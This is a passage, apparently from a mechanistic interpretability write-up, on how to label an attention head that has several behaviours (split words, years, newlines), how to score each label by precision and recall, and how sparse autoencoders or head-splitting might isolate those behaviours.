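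Three labels fit the evidence better. Each can have its own trigger and limits, and we can measure what each leaves out. Suppose that, of the head's 100 strongest attention links, 50 are in split words, 30 in years and 20 between newlines. The label "attends from a newline to an earlier newline" would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2. Its recall would be higher on fixed-width prose that mentions few years, so the score needs to be reported with the kind of text used.

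Giving a component several labels makes more sense for an attention head than for a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone doesn't indicate to later layers which of its triggers was present. A head can write in many directions, so it could mark a year in one and a line width in another, and later components could read each separately.

Luger and colleagues hope eventually to replace heads with units that each have one behaviour. For this head, that would mean finding weights for three smaller heads whose combined output reproduces the original's. This would be a strong replacement test of the three labels, but nobody has done it yet. Some behaviours may also be spread over several heads, and splitting one head would not isolate them. However, Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example of such a behaviour in a real language model.

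Using a different unit can also split one operation into too many parts. SAEs trained on attention outputs would probably separate newlines from years, but they also split general copying, as described earlier. Whatever the unit, studying one attention link at a time can miss rules of priority. For example, a head might attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, just by giving A a higher score. Detecting that rule requires comparing inputs that contain both A and B with inputs that contain only B.
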